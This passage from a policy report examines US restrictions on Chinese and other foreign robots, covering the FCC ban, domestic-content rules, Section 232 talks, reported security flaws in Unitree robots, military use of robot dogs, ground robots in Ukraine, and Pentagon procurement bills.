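The ban also does not cover parts, unlike the drone entry. Sidley notes that an actuator or battery for a ground robot is not covered when sold on its own. Michael Sobolik wanted Washington to begin with Chinese sensors and actuators, which the ban leaves out when they are sold separately.

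Chinese robots that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, including Unitree's G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and its Go2, B2 and A2 quadrupeds (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). Owners can keep using them, and a waiver lets makers send software updates until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware, so Unitree could not sell Americans a G1 with a better hand or a newer chip without further permission. The ban will therefore have a greater effect as Chinese models improve.

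The FCC could also stop imports and sales of models it has already approved. It has had a procedure for this since October 2025, and in June 2026 it used that procedure against some equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. Unitree named this risk in its share prospectus.

The ban does not cover federal government purchases, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in July that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries.

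### Conditional approval

Foreign makers can apply until 1 January 2028 for an exemption called conditional approval, which only the Pentagon can grant for robots. An application lists the company's owners, its directors' nationalities, the country of origin of every part, and the reasons the product is not already made in the United States. It must also include a dated plan for American production that covers hiring, factory space in square feet and investment. The company then reports on its progress every quarter. According to Sidley, a company can lose its approval and the right to apply again.

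The FCC granted the first conditional approvals on 9 September 2026, six weeks after the ban, to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. Four sources had told Reuters to expect exemptions for many non-Chinese suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says the ban's text is neutral between countries but is widely understood to target China. Unitree seems unlikely to win approval because the Pentagon, which would decide its application, lists it as a Chinese military company.

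### Known flaws in Chinese robots

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the three security incidents that the agencies cited when they asked for the ban.

The earliest, from April 2025, concerned an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the Go1 came with a remote-access service that connected to a server whenever the robot was online. Anyone with the service's key could look through the robot's cameras and control it.

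In September 2025 the same researchers published an attack on newer Unitree robots, including the G1. These robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and all of them used the same encryption key. A nearby attacker could connect to one and hide a command in the Wi-Fi settings, which the robot would run with full privileges. The hijacked robot could then find and infect others within range. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems.

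The third incident, in early 2026, gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and floor plans of as many as 7,000 household robots. The details match a flaw reported that February in the Romo, a vacuum cleaner made by DJI.

The Bluetooth and vacuum cleaner flaws look like carelessness. The Go1 service is more suspicious because Unitree installed it without telling buyers, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese government used it. The case for the ban does not depend on intent, because attackers can exploit accidental flaws and a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work.

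The ban fits this evidence poorly because it depends on where a robot and its parts were made. A robot assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts could have equally bad software and still be sold. Where a robot was designed does not affect whether it is banned, although the Pentagon asks about it in applications. The G1 and other models with known flaws remain on the market.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, will require makers of connected products to meet security requirements from December 2027, wherever they build them. Those requirements should catch shared encryption keys, but a manufacturer might still get a deliberate backdoor past the checks. The American ban is better suited to that threat, at least for complete robots.

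China's commerce ministry said the supposedly non-discriminatory American measures discriminated against Chinese companies, and threatened "resolute countermeasures". The Husqvarna approvals partly support the complaint, though Husqvarna had to apply for them.

### The domestic-content test

A robot needs no exemption if it counts as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules for federal purchases. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

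The table applies the test to a humanoid assembled in the United States. It uses the midpoints of McKinsey's cost ranges: 50% for actuators, 15% for sensors, 12.5% for computing and 7.5% for batteries. The remaining 15% covers the frame, wiring and other parts, which are assumed to be American.

| Imported parts | American share of parts cost | Until the end of 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
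| All actuators | 50% | Fails | Fails |
| Half the actuators, by cost | 75% | Passes | Just fails |
| Sensors, computing and batteries | 65% | Just fails | Fails |
| Sensors and computing | 72.5% | Passes | Fails |
| Computing and batteries | 80% | Passes | Passes |

McKinsey puts actuators at 40 to 60% of a robot's cost, and a robot with imported actuators fails the domestic-content test anywhere in that range. If actuators were only 30% of the cost, as Interact Analysis suggests for some advanced robots, the robot could pass until the end of 2028, but every other part would have to be American, including the computer. An Nvidia module made in Taiwan would count as foreign, although Nvidia is an American company.

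Tesla would therefore fail the test if it sold an Optimus with the Chinese actuators it reportedly buys, wherever it assembled the robot. Moving actuator production to Thailand would not help. Figure AI, which designs its own actuators, is better placed if it also makes them in the United States. The London start-up Humanoid would need an exemption or an American factory, because German actuators count as foreign too.

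A higher price for American parts also makes the test easier to pass. A robot with $15,000 of Chinese actuators and $15,000 of American parts fails at 50%, but it would pass if the maker paid about $28,000 for the same American parts.

#### Chinese magnets in an American actuator

Under federal purchasing regulations, an actuator built in the United States with Chinese magnets would probably count as American. The regulations define a component as an article incorporated directly into the finished product, which includes a robot's actuator but not the magnets inside it. Under the usual reading, the actuator's full cost therefore counts as domestic, including the magnets.

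No ruling seems to have applied this reading to a robot actuator, and the answer is less clear for a company that builds its own joints. The FCC might then treat the motors, gears and magnets as components of the robot itself. The magnets would hardly affect the result, since 4.5 kg per robot at an assumed $100 a kilogram is $450, or 1.5% of a $30,000 parts bill. Imported gearboxes would matter much more, at 15 to 25% of the total.

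A maker can therefore pass the test and still depend completely on Chinese magnets. If Beijing delayed export licences, its production could stop. A robot with German actuators and Japanese magnets would not depend on Chinese licences, but it would be barred from sale. The test encourages companies to assemble joints in the United States but does little to reduce China's control over rare earths.

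### The Section 232 proclamation

The ban leaves out fixed industrial robots, but a separate American investigation may lead to restrictions on them. The Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts on 2 September 2025, according to a notice from its Bureau of Industry and Security. The investigation also covered machining centres, grinders, presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters, the Chinese news site ifeng reports.

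On 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted the finding that these imports threaten to impair national security (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*). He issued a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), under Section 232, the law also used for the drone tariffs. It sets no tariff and names no country, but directs the commerce secretary and the US trade representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, Trump may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production.

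The proclamation rests mainly on a shortage of American capacity. The United States produces less robotics and industrial equipment than it uses, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). Michelle Sun calculates that imports made up $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools the country bought in 2025. To replace those imports, American factories would have to raise output by 63 to 83%, even if demand stayed flat.

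That shortage is also the main reason to hesitate over tariffs. Critics had warned that duties would raise equipment costs and undermine Trump's manufacturing goals. The delay also postponed any price rise until after the November midterm elections, in which the cost of living was a leading issue. According to the Taiwanese site Yam News, it was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks over tariffs after such an investigation, following those into wind turbines and aircraft.

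A tariff on parts could hurt the companies it was meant to help. If imported actuators make up half of a humanoid's parts cost, a 25% duty on them would raise that cost by 12.5%. The duty could also make the Covered List test harder to pass, because the Buy American rules count import duty as part of a component's cost. A robot with 33% imported parts by cost passes today, but a 25% duty on those parts would reduce the American share from 67% to about 62%, and the robot would fail.

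### Why Washington did not use an anti-subsidy duty

In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives, "We don't want state-subsidized robotics attacking us in America", according to Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026), which cites Politico. But neither the ban nor the proclamation requires anyone to measure a subsidy.

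A countervailing duty would require measuring the subsidies, and the result might disappoint its supporters. There is no reliable total for Chinese support to humanoid makers, and Unitree makes a profit. According to China Electronics News's figures, the average foreign humanoid sold in 2025 cost nearly five times as much as the average Chinese one, partly because many Chinese models are small. Closing that gap would take a tariff of roughly 370%, and known subsidies almost certainly do not come close to justifying a duty that high. An import ban would keep the robots out regardless of why they are cheap.

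### What other governments spend

Governments outside China are also paying to build up their own industries, but the headline sums are hard to compare because most cover much more than robots.

| Government | Main instrument | Sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected market, and a stake in a magnet maker | $400 million for shares in MP Materials, 2025 | Rare earths and magnets, with a guaranteed minimum price of $110 a kilogram |
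| European Union | Grants through existing programmes | About €1 billion, announced in 2025 | The use of AI in ten industries, one of which is robotics |
| Japan | Support for Japanese AI models | About 1 trillion yen ($6 billion) over five years, planned in late 2025 | General AI models, partly for use in robots |
| South Korea | Alliance of companies, universities and the state | More than 1 trillion won ($700 million) by 2030 | Humanoids, with public and private money combined |
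| South Korea | State-backed growth fund | 150 trillion won ($100 billion) over five years | Chips, AI, batteries and other industries, including robots |

Only the South Korean alliance's figure is for humanoids, and it includes some private money. It averages about $140 million a year over five years. Chinese public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026.

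South Korea's growth fund amounts to roughly $20 billion a year and China's guidance funds to about $7 billion. Nobody knows how much of either will reach robot makers, so these totals are weak evidence of which country supports them more.

The larger difference is that none of these governments seems to have a civilian purchasing programme like China's public tenders or State Grid's $1 billion plan. They fund research, parts and factories, so companies have to find their own customers. American start-ups rely heavily on private investors instead, and Figure AI alone raised more than $1 billion in September 2025. That money can pay for years of development, but investors will eventually want sales.

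### Who the ban hurts

The ban treats allies much like China unless they obtain exemptions. A company that designs a robot in California and builds it in Canada, Britain, Japan or South Korea is subject to the ban, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. The content test gives no credit for components from allied countries, although the Pentagon's own purchasing rules do.

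Washington had less restrictive models for its robot ban. The drone tariffs are lower for allies, and the House bill on Pentagon purchases targets only foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars applies to companies with ties to China or Russia and phases in its restrictions by model year. A similar rule for robots would have kept out Unitree without requiring a Swedish lawn mower company to submit a plan for a factory in the United States.

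The ban will at first hurt American laboratories less than its critics fear, because they can still buy the G1 and the H2. The Nvidia research robot based on the H2 can presumably go ahead too. But laboratories will lose access to newer machines, and another FCC proposal could restrict them further. Importers can currently bring in up to 4,000 foreign robots for research and development without authorisation, and the FCC has proposed cutting that to 40. If the limit applies to each importer, a university laboratory could manage with 40, but a company that wanted hundreds of robots to collect training data could not.

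Future industrial buyers may lose the most. A 300,000-yuan Chinese humanoid could pay for itself in 2.5 years where wages are high. At the average foreign price of 510,000 yuan, payback would take 4.25 years.

### Whether exclusion builds a rival industry

Supporters of the ban expect it to help domestic robot makers as the earlier ban helped domestic drone makers. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called the drone measure "a shot in the arm for the domestic drone industry" in a statement published by the FCC. Skydio's expansion supports that view, but American makers of crop-spraying drones replaced only a small part of the sales DJI lost.

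The robot market that the ban frees up is also small. Chinese makers exported about one in six of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. The United States provided at most a third of Unitree's foreign revenue in the latest period its prospectus covers. If that share held for all Chinese humanoid exports, Americans bought at most about 1,400 in those six months, or nearly 3,000 a year.

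If all of those buyers switched to American robots, costs would fall, but not by enough to close a gap of several hundred per cent. Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped about 1,000 humanoids between them in 2025, so an extra 3,000 would double their cumulative output twice. At a learning rate of 10%, that would cut costs by 19%. Many buyers would not switch at all, since a laboratory that chose a $6,000 robot may not be able to afford one that costs ten times as much.

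The investments announced so far are only partly a response to the ban. Fanuc, Teradyne Robotics and Yaskawa plan to expand production in the United States, but they mainly make robot arms, most of which the ban does not cover. The threat of Section 232 tariffs gives them a stronger reason to build there. Bob Little, a former robotics strategy chief at the parts maker Novanta, thinks the United States most needs help with sensors, actuators and precision gears. The ban gives robot makers a reason to buy those parts from American factories, but it does not fund the factories.

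The lost sales will hardly affect Chinese makers at first. The American share of Unitree's revenue had already fallen from 19.5% to 13.3% before the ban, while the share from all foreign sales stayed above 40%. At 13.3%, American sales in the first nine months of 2026 would have been about 240 million yuan ($35 million). Other foreign markets are worth at least twice as much to the company. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) cites Kangyuxiao Li of the research firm Morningstar, who said the ban would not materially slow China's development of humanoids.

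Losing the American market entirely would also do little to slow Chinese makers' progress down the learning curve. It would reduce their production by about 6% of world output, which at a 10% learning rate would leave their costs less than 1% higher than otherwise.

The ban would hurt China's makers more if Europe copied it, because they would then lose access to most of the high-wage countries where a humanoid pays for itself fastest. The EU has so far preferred duties, which require proof of subsidy and harm. Europe has few humanoid makers that imports could harm, but EU law also lets the Commission act when subsidised imports hold back the creation of a new industry. The Commission does not appear to have opened such a case on humanoids, and XPeng still plans to start selling its robots in Europe in 2027.

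## Military uses of a subsidised robot supply chain

American officials barred new foreign ground robots partly because they feared spying, but armies can also use such robots. Chinese soldiers have trained with robot dogs made by Unitree, which calls itself a civilian company. Civilian sales and public money paid for the factories that build these robots, so the army can draw on the factories without having to fund them.

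### What an army can take from a civilian industry

Armies have so far shown more interest in robot dogs than in humanoids. Unitree sold 33,294 robot dogs and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its cheapest dogs cost less than $3,000, according to a July 2025 investigation by Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions risks. Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, costs $75,000. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has admitted that Spot is more capable, but an army could buy 25 of Unitree's cheapest dogs for the same money.

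Robot parts are easier to adapt for military use than finished robots. A lidar sensor measures distance in the same way on a delivery robot as on a weapon. According to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), RoboSense probably supplies the sensors on the "robot wolves", armed quadrupeds that the Chinese army used in recent landing exercises. An army order for 1,000 wolves with two sensors each would be less than 1% of the lidar units RoboSense sold for robots in the first half of 2026, and the army would benefit from prices that civilian demand had already lowered. Motors and battery cells can also be used in both civilian and military robots, and an engineer who has taught a commercial robot to climb stairs can do the same for a defence contractor.

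Martina (2026) reports for Reuters in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations the US military had helped to fund. Chinese manufacturing then made the dogs cheap.

An army still has to add a lot to a commercial robot, which may not be built to survive mud, frost or a nearby explosion. These robots are often controlled over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which an enemy can jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. An enemy might also take control of them, as researchers have done with Unitree's robots. Military radios switch frequencies and encrypt their messages, but they cost more and sell in small numbers, which reduces the price advantage. Reliable autonomy is even harder to add.

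The Chinese army would also depend on Unitree's foreign suppliers. Imported materials make up about 20% of Unitree's purchases, according to its share prospectus. In April 2026 Kharon traced some of these to distributors of Nvidia's Jetson modules, Intel cameras, and American and European power chips. Sunny Cheung thinks the 20% figure is too low because it misses Japanese and German components. Simple robot dogs can run on Chinese processors, but Washington could interrupt the supply of parts for more advanced ones.

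### Robot dogs and robot wolves

Commercial robot dogs have appeared in Chinese military footage since at least 2024. That May, the state broadcaster CCTV showed Unitree's B1 working alongside soldiers and armed drones in a joint exercise with Cambodia. In April 2025 the military released a video of a robot with the Unitree Go2 logo firing an automatic rifle. In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing, which the local government set up with Huawei, posted pictures of two Unitree dogs in a military training exercise, one carrying a rifle and the other launching a rocket. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer Unitree model with wheels on its legs appeared in joint drills in Mongolia in 2026.

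The robot wolf is made by Wuba Intelligent Technology, which belongs to China South Industries, a large state-owned arms group. The wolf appeared in parades in 2025 and in urban warfare drills that CCTV broadcast in March 2026. It can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. CCTV reported that it identifies and aims at targets by itself but that a person decides whether to fire. FDD goes further, describing the wolves as able to act autonomously on the battlefield. CCTV's account is probably more accurate, since state television has little reason to play down a Chinese weapon. None of the footage shows how the wolf performs when an enemy jams its radio or shoots at it.

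The army turned to an arms company for its robot wolf, which suggests it does not consider commercial robot dogs adequate weapons. Analysts Kharon consulted in 2025 thought robot dogs had limited battlefield use for now.

### How the makers are connected to the army

Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing uses civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces, and defence research to help industry. The 15th Five-Year Plan continues this policy and calls for closer integration between high-tech manufacturing and new combat capabilities, according to FDD. Much of the transfer can happen through ordinary purchases. For example, a university whose laboratories do classified defence work buys robots for research, and what the laboratories learn about mounting or controlling a weapon can reach an arms maker or an army unit without the robot's manufacturer ever dealing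 with the military.

Kharon examined procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. North University of China, which has a long record in weapons research, stated that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Tongji University, which has bid for army contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in 2025, including ten humanoids, and said they were for research and teaching. But ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* describes universities and research institutes as Unitree's most reliable customers, and nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought from it over five years. With that many academic buyers, some would have defence ties even if Unitree did not seek military customers.

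Unitree says it does not sell to China's military. In 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to weaponise their robots or help others to do so. Caixin's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025) reports that Unitree repeated that it is a civilian business when it prepared to sell shares. The pledge commits the companies to check customers' intentions only "when possible", and customers can resell the robots. A picture of an armed Unitree robot dog does not prove that Unitree approved the weapon, because US Marines fitted one with a rocket launcher in November 2023.

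Unitree's silence on the exercises is equally hard to interpret. Austin Wang, who studies emerging technology at the RAND Corporation, points out that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would make it illegal for the company to reveal what it knew about the army's use of its robots.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree dogs, some of them armed, have appeared in Chinese military exercises and videos | State television, an army video, a college's post | Documented |
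| Unitree sold robots to universities that hold licences for classified defence work | Procurement records | Documented |
| Unitree received money from sources connected to the military | Its March 2026 filings, according to FDD, which gives no amount | Documented, size unknown |
| RoboSense sensors guide the robot wolf | FDD's judgement that this is likely | Inferred |
| Unitree sold robots directly to the army | No published contract, and the company denies it | Unproven |
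| Unitree's technology is in the robot wolf | The data firm Baweitong has agreements with both Unitree and Wuba | Weak inference |

### Ground robots in Ukraine

The best evidence of how ground robots are used in war comes from Ukraine. Russian attack drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so Ukrainian brigades increasingly send small robots, mostly on wheels or tracks. These robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority were supply runs, but the robots also evacuated wounded soldiers, laid and cleared mines, scouted, launched drones and attacked Russian positions.

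The figures come from a system that gives units points to spend on equipment for each successful mission. Units have a reason to log every success, and perhaps to exaggerate, while failed missions do not show up. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* reports a battalion commander's estimate for the Third Army Corps, one of the formations that have relied on robots most, so the estimate does not represent the whole army.

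Ukraine's orders for ground robots passed 22,000 between January and July 2026, or about 3,100 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. If deliveries kept to that pace and the fleet did not shrink, Ukraine lost at most about 3,100 robots a month. At October's rate of successful missions, each robot would then have completed an average of at least ten before it was lost. The real number may be much higher, since the fleet has been growing. Still, the army plainly expects to lose these machines, so their price matters more than it would for a tank.

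Russian losses are less certain. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November. The figure of over 4,000 may include robots that Ukrainian drones damaged but did not destroy.

Robots have done worse as attackers. In the autumn of 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the assault, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). The robots carried grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the story to Russian sources, who had an incentive to publicise a Ukrainian failure. Axe expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building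 tens of thousands of robots.

Most of these machines still depend on a human driver, though that is changing. A Ukrainian National Guard unit recently had a robot drive itself almost 20 km, according to *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026). The robot followed a map made from the troops' earlier scan of the route. Its crew stopped steering but kept watching for mines and Russian drones. A robot that can stay on its route through a patch of jamming is harder to stop. This autonomy does not include choosing targets, and a fresh shell crater could block a robot that relied only on the map.

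Humanoids have barely been used by militaries. The American start-up Foundation reportedly sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine for trials in early 2026, but there seems to be no public evidence that they did useful work.

### Whether cheap volume decides the matter

China makes more robots, motors and batteries than any other country. If armies come to lose ground robots as quickly as they now lose drones, the side that can replace them fastest and most cheaply will have a large advantage. In that case, China's subsidies would have built a reserve of military capacity, even if every subsidised firm had aimed to sell only to factories and shopping centres. According to a government document that Kharon reviewed, emergency public funding saved Unitree from possible collapse in 2017. Without that money, Unitree might never have made the cheap Go2 that the army has filmed.

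The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument, because robots there are expendable and numbers matter. But Ukraine has no civilian robot industry comparable in size to China's, and in seven months it still ordered two-thirds as many ground robots as Unitree sold quadrupeds in three years. It could do this because a tracked cart with a camera and a radio is easy to build once the motors, cells and electronics are available. The advantage therefore lies with the country that sells the parts rather than the country with the most robot makers, and China is both. In such a war, Beijing would gain more from withholding motors and magnets, as it did with Skydio's batteries, than from having 150 humanoid makers.

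Legs also weaken the volume argument. Firgelli's energy-use figures imply that a 100 kg two-legged robot would need 1.1 to 2.7 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 5 to 14 kg of battery, to cover the 20 km that the Ukrainian robot drove. A wheeled robot of the same weight would need less than 0.3 kilowatt-hours on firm ground, though mud would narrow the gap. The small Go2 carries only about 8 kg, far too little for most supply runs. Legs are worth using on stairs and rubble, which fits with the Chinese army's footage, much of which shows urban combat. Most of China's humanoid capacity would be of little use in a war fought mainly over fields and roads.

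The military value of a large supply of robots depends most on whether they are autonomous or remotely controlled. An operator driving a robot from a cellar is safer than a soldier driving a truck, but the army still needs the operator. If each robot needs its own, 10,000 humanoids require 10,000 operators and 10,000 video links that an enemy can jam. The Chinese researchers Michael Sobolik cites, who thought a large group of humanoids could achieve what one could not, assumed that someone could control the group. China's lead is currently in hardware, but if software could let one person direct a hundred robots, the side with more robots would gain an enormous advantage, and the factories would matter as much as Sobolik fears.

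The Pentagon is relying on advances in software. It committed more than $115 million to ground robots in 2026 and wants more complex autonomous systems than Ukraine's. This approach would work if autonomy arrives soon, but otherwise the United States may have a small number of sophisticated machines in a kind of war that uses up thousands a month.

### Other armies, and the talks on autonomous weapons

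Armies that could never develop a robot dog can also buy a cheap one. In August 2022 a Russian company showed a robot dog with a rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow, and observers soon identified it as a Unitree model sold online. Anyone with a few thousand dollars and a reseller can do the same, including an armed group. China's new licence rule for exports of advanced legged robots may slow this, but it will not bring back the robots already abroad, and smaller dogs may fall outside it.

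Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, but they have not reached a binding agreement. The talks work by consensus, so any member can block a result. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026, and a review conference was due to consider them in November 2026. At the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, more than 150 countries voted in late 2025 for a resolution to move the work towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it.

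China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them very narrowly in a 2022 paper. To be unacceptable, a weapon must be lethal, operate without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human expectations. Under this definition, the robot wolf as CCTV described it would be acceptable because a person decides when it fires, and so would almost any armed robot that can be switched off.

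Even a stricter rule would be hard to enforce on robots like these. An inspector can count missiles, but a robot dog that waits for permission to fire may look identical to one that does not, since the difference could be a software update.

### The Pentagon's list and the GUARD Act

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree and RoboSense to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the law behind it. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the update also removed 10 entities. In February, the Pentagon had briefly published a version that included Unitree, then withdrew it without explanation. FDD links the withdrawal to Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

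Being on the Pentagon's list brings no immediate sanctions. It bars the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts with a listed company from 30 June 2026 and from buying its products indirectly a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List would hurt Unitree much more, because the company could lose access to Nvidia's chips. In June, FDD asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Unitree qualifies.

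The Pentagon can list a company as a Chinese military company without proof that it sold anything to the army. *DJI Responds to Court Ruling, Denies Military Ties Despite Pentagon Designation* (DroneXL, 2025) reports that when a court upheld DJI's listing in 2025, it relied on the drones' substantial military and civilian uses and treated DJI's policies against military use as irrelevant. DJI stresses that the court found no misuse by the Chinese military. By the court's reasoning, Unitree's 2022 pledge not to weaponise its robots would probably not get it removed from the list. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (WNYC) reports that the Chinese embassy called the lists discriminatory.

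Congress may go further. On 22 July 2026 the House passed its annual defence bill with a provision, Section 163, that stops the Pentagon from buying or leasing humanoids from China and other adversaries. Bill Sponsor, a site that publishes American legislation, has the committee's version of the text. It also bars humanoids that:

- contain firmware, software or AI models provided by a company from an adversary country, or
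- allow such a company remote access or control over updates.

The Pentagon could waive the ban for research, security testing and counterintelligence if it kept the robot isolated from its networks. Ordinary commercial parts that were not designed for humanoids and cannot send data are allowed, so Chinese magnets and battery cells would not disqualify an American robot. The clause on AI models could apply more broadly than its drafters expected. For example, it is unclear whether an American robot would be allowed if it used Nvidia's Cosmos Reason, which is built on an Alibaba model.

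Section 163 also leaves out the ordinary robot dogs that the Chinese army uses, because it covers only machines with arms capable of dexterous manipulation. American police departments, universities and the US military have regularly bought Unitree's robots, according to The Wire China. A separate bill that FDD (2026) described in March would go further by barring the use of federal money for adversary-made humanoids and wheeled or tracked ground robots.

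Press reports often call Section 163 the GUARD Act, but that is the name of a different bill from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. His bill would give security agencies a year to decide whether communications equipment in Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds is an unacceptable risk, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*. If they missed the deadline, the equipment would go on the Covered List automatically. The House's defence bill includes the requirement to begin that review, according to the Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). Six days after the House vote, the FCC put foreign ground robots on the Covered List, which left the agencies with much less to decide.

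Section 163 had apparently not become law by early December 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate armed services committee's version, and there seems to be no published compromise. Cleary Trade Watch expects the provision to have little practical effect because other rules already limit what the Pentagon can buy. It would matter mainly for Chinese humanoid makers that are not on the 1260H list, since the FCC's ban does not apply to federal purchases.
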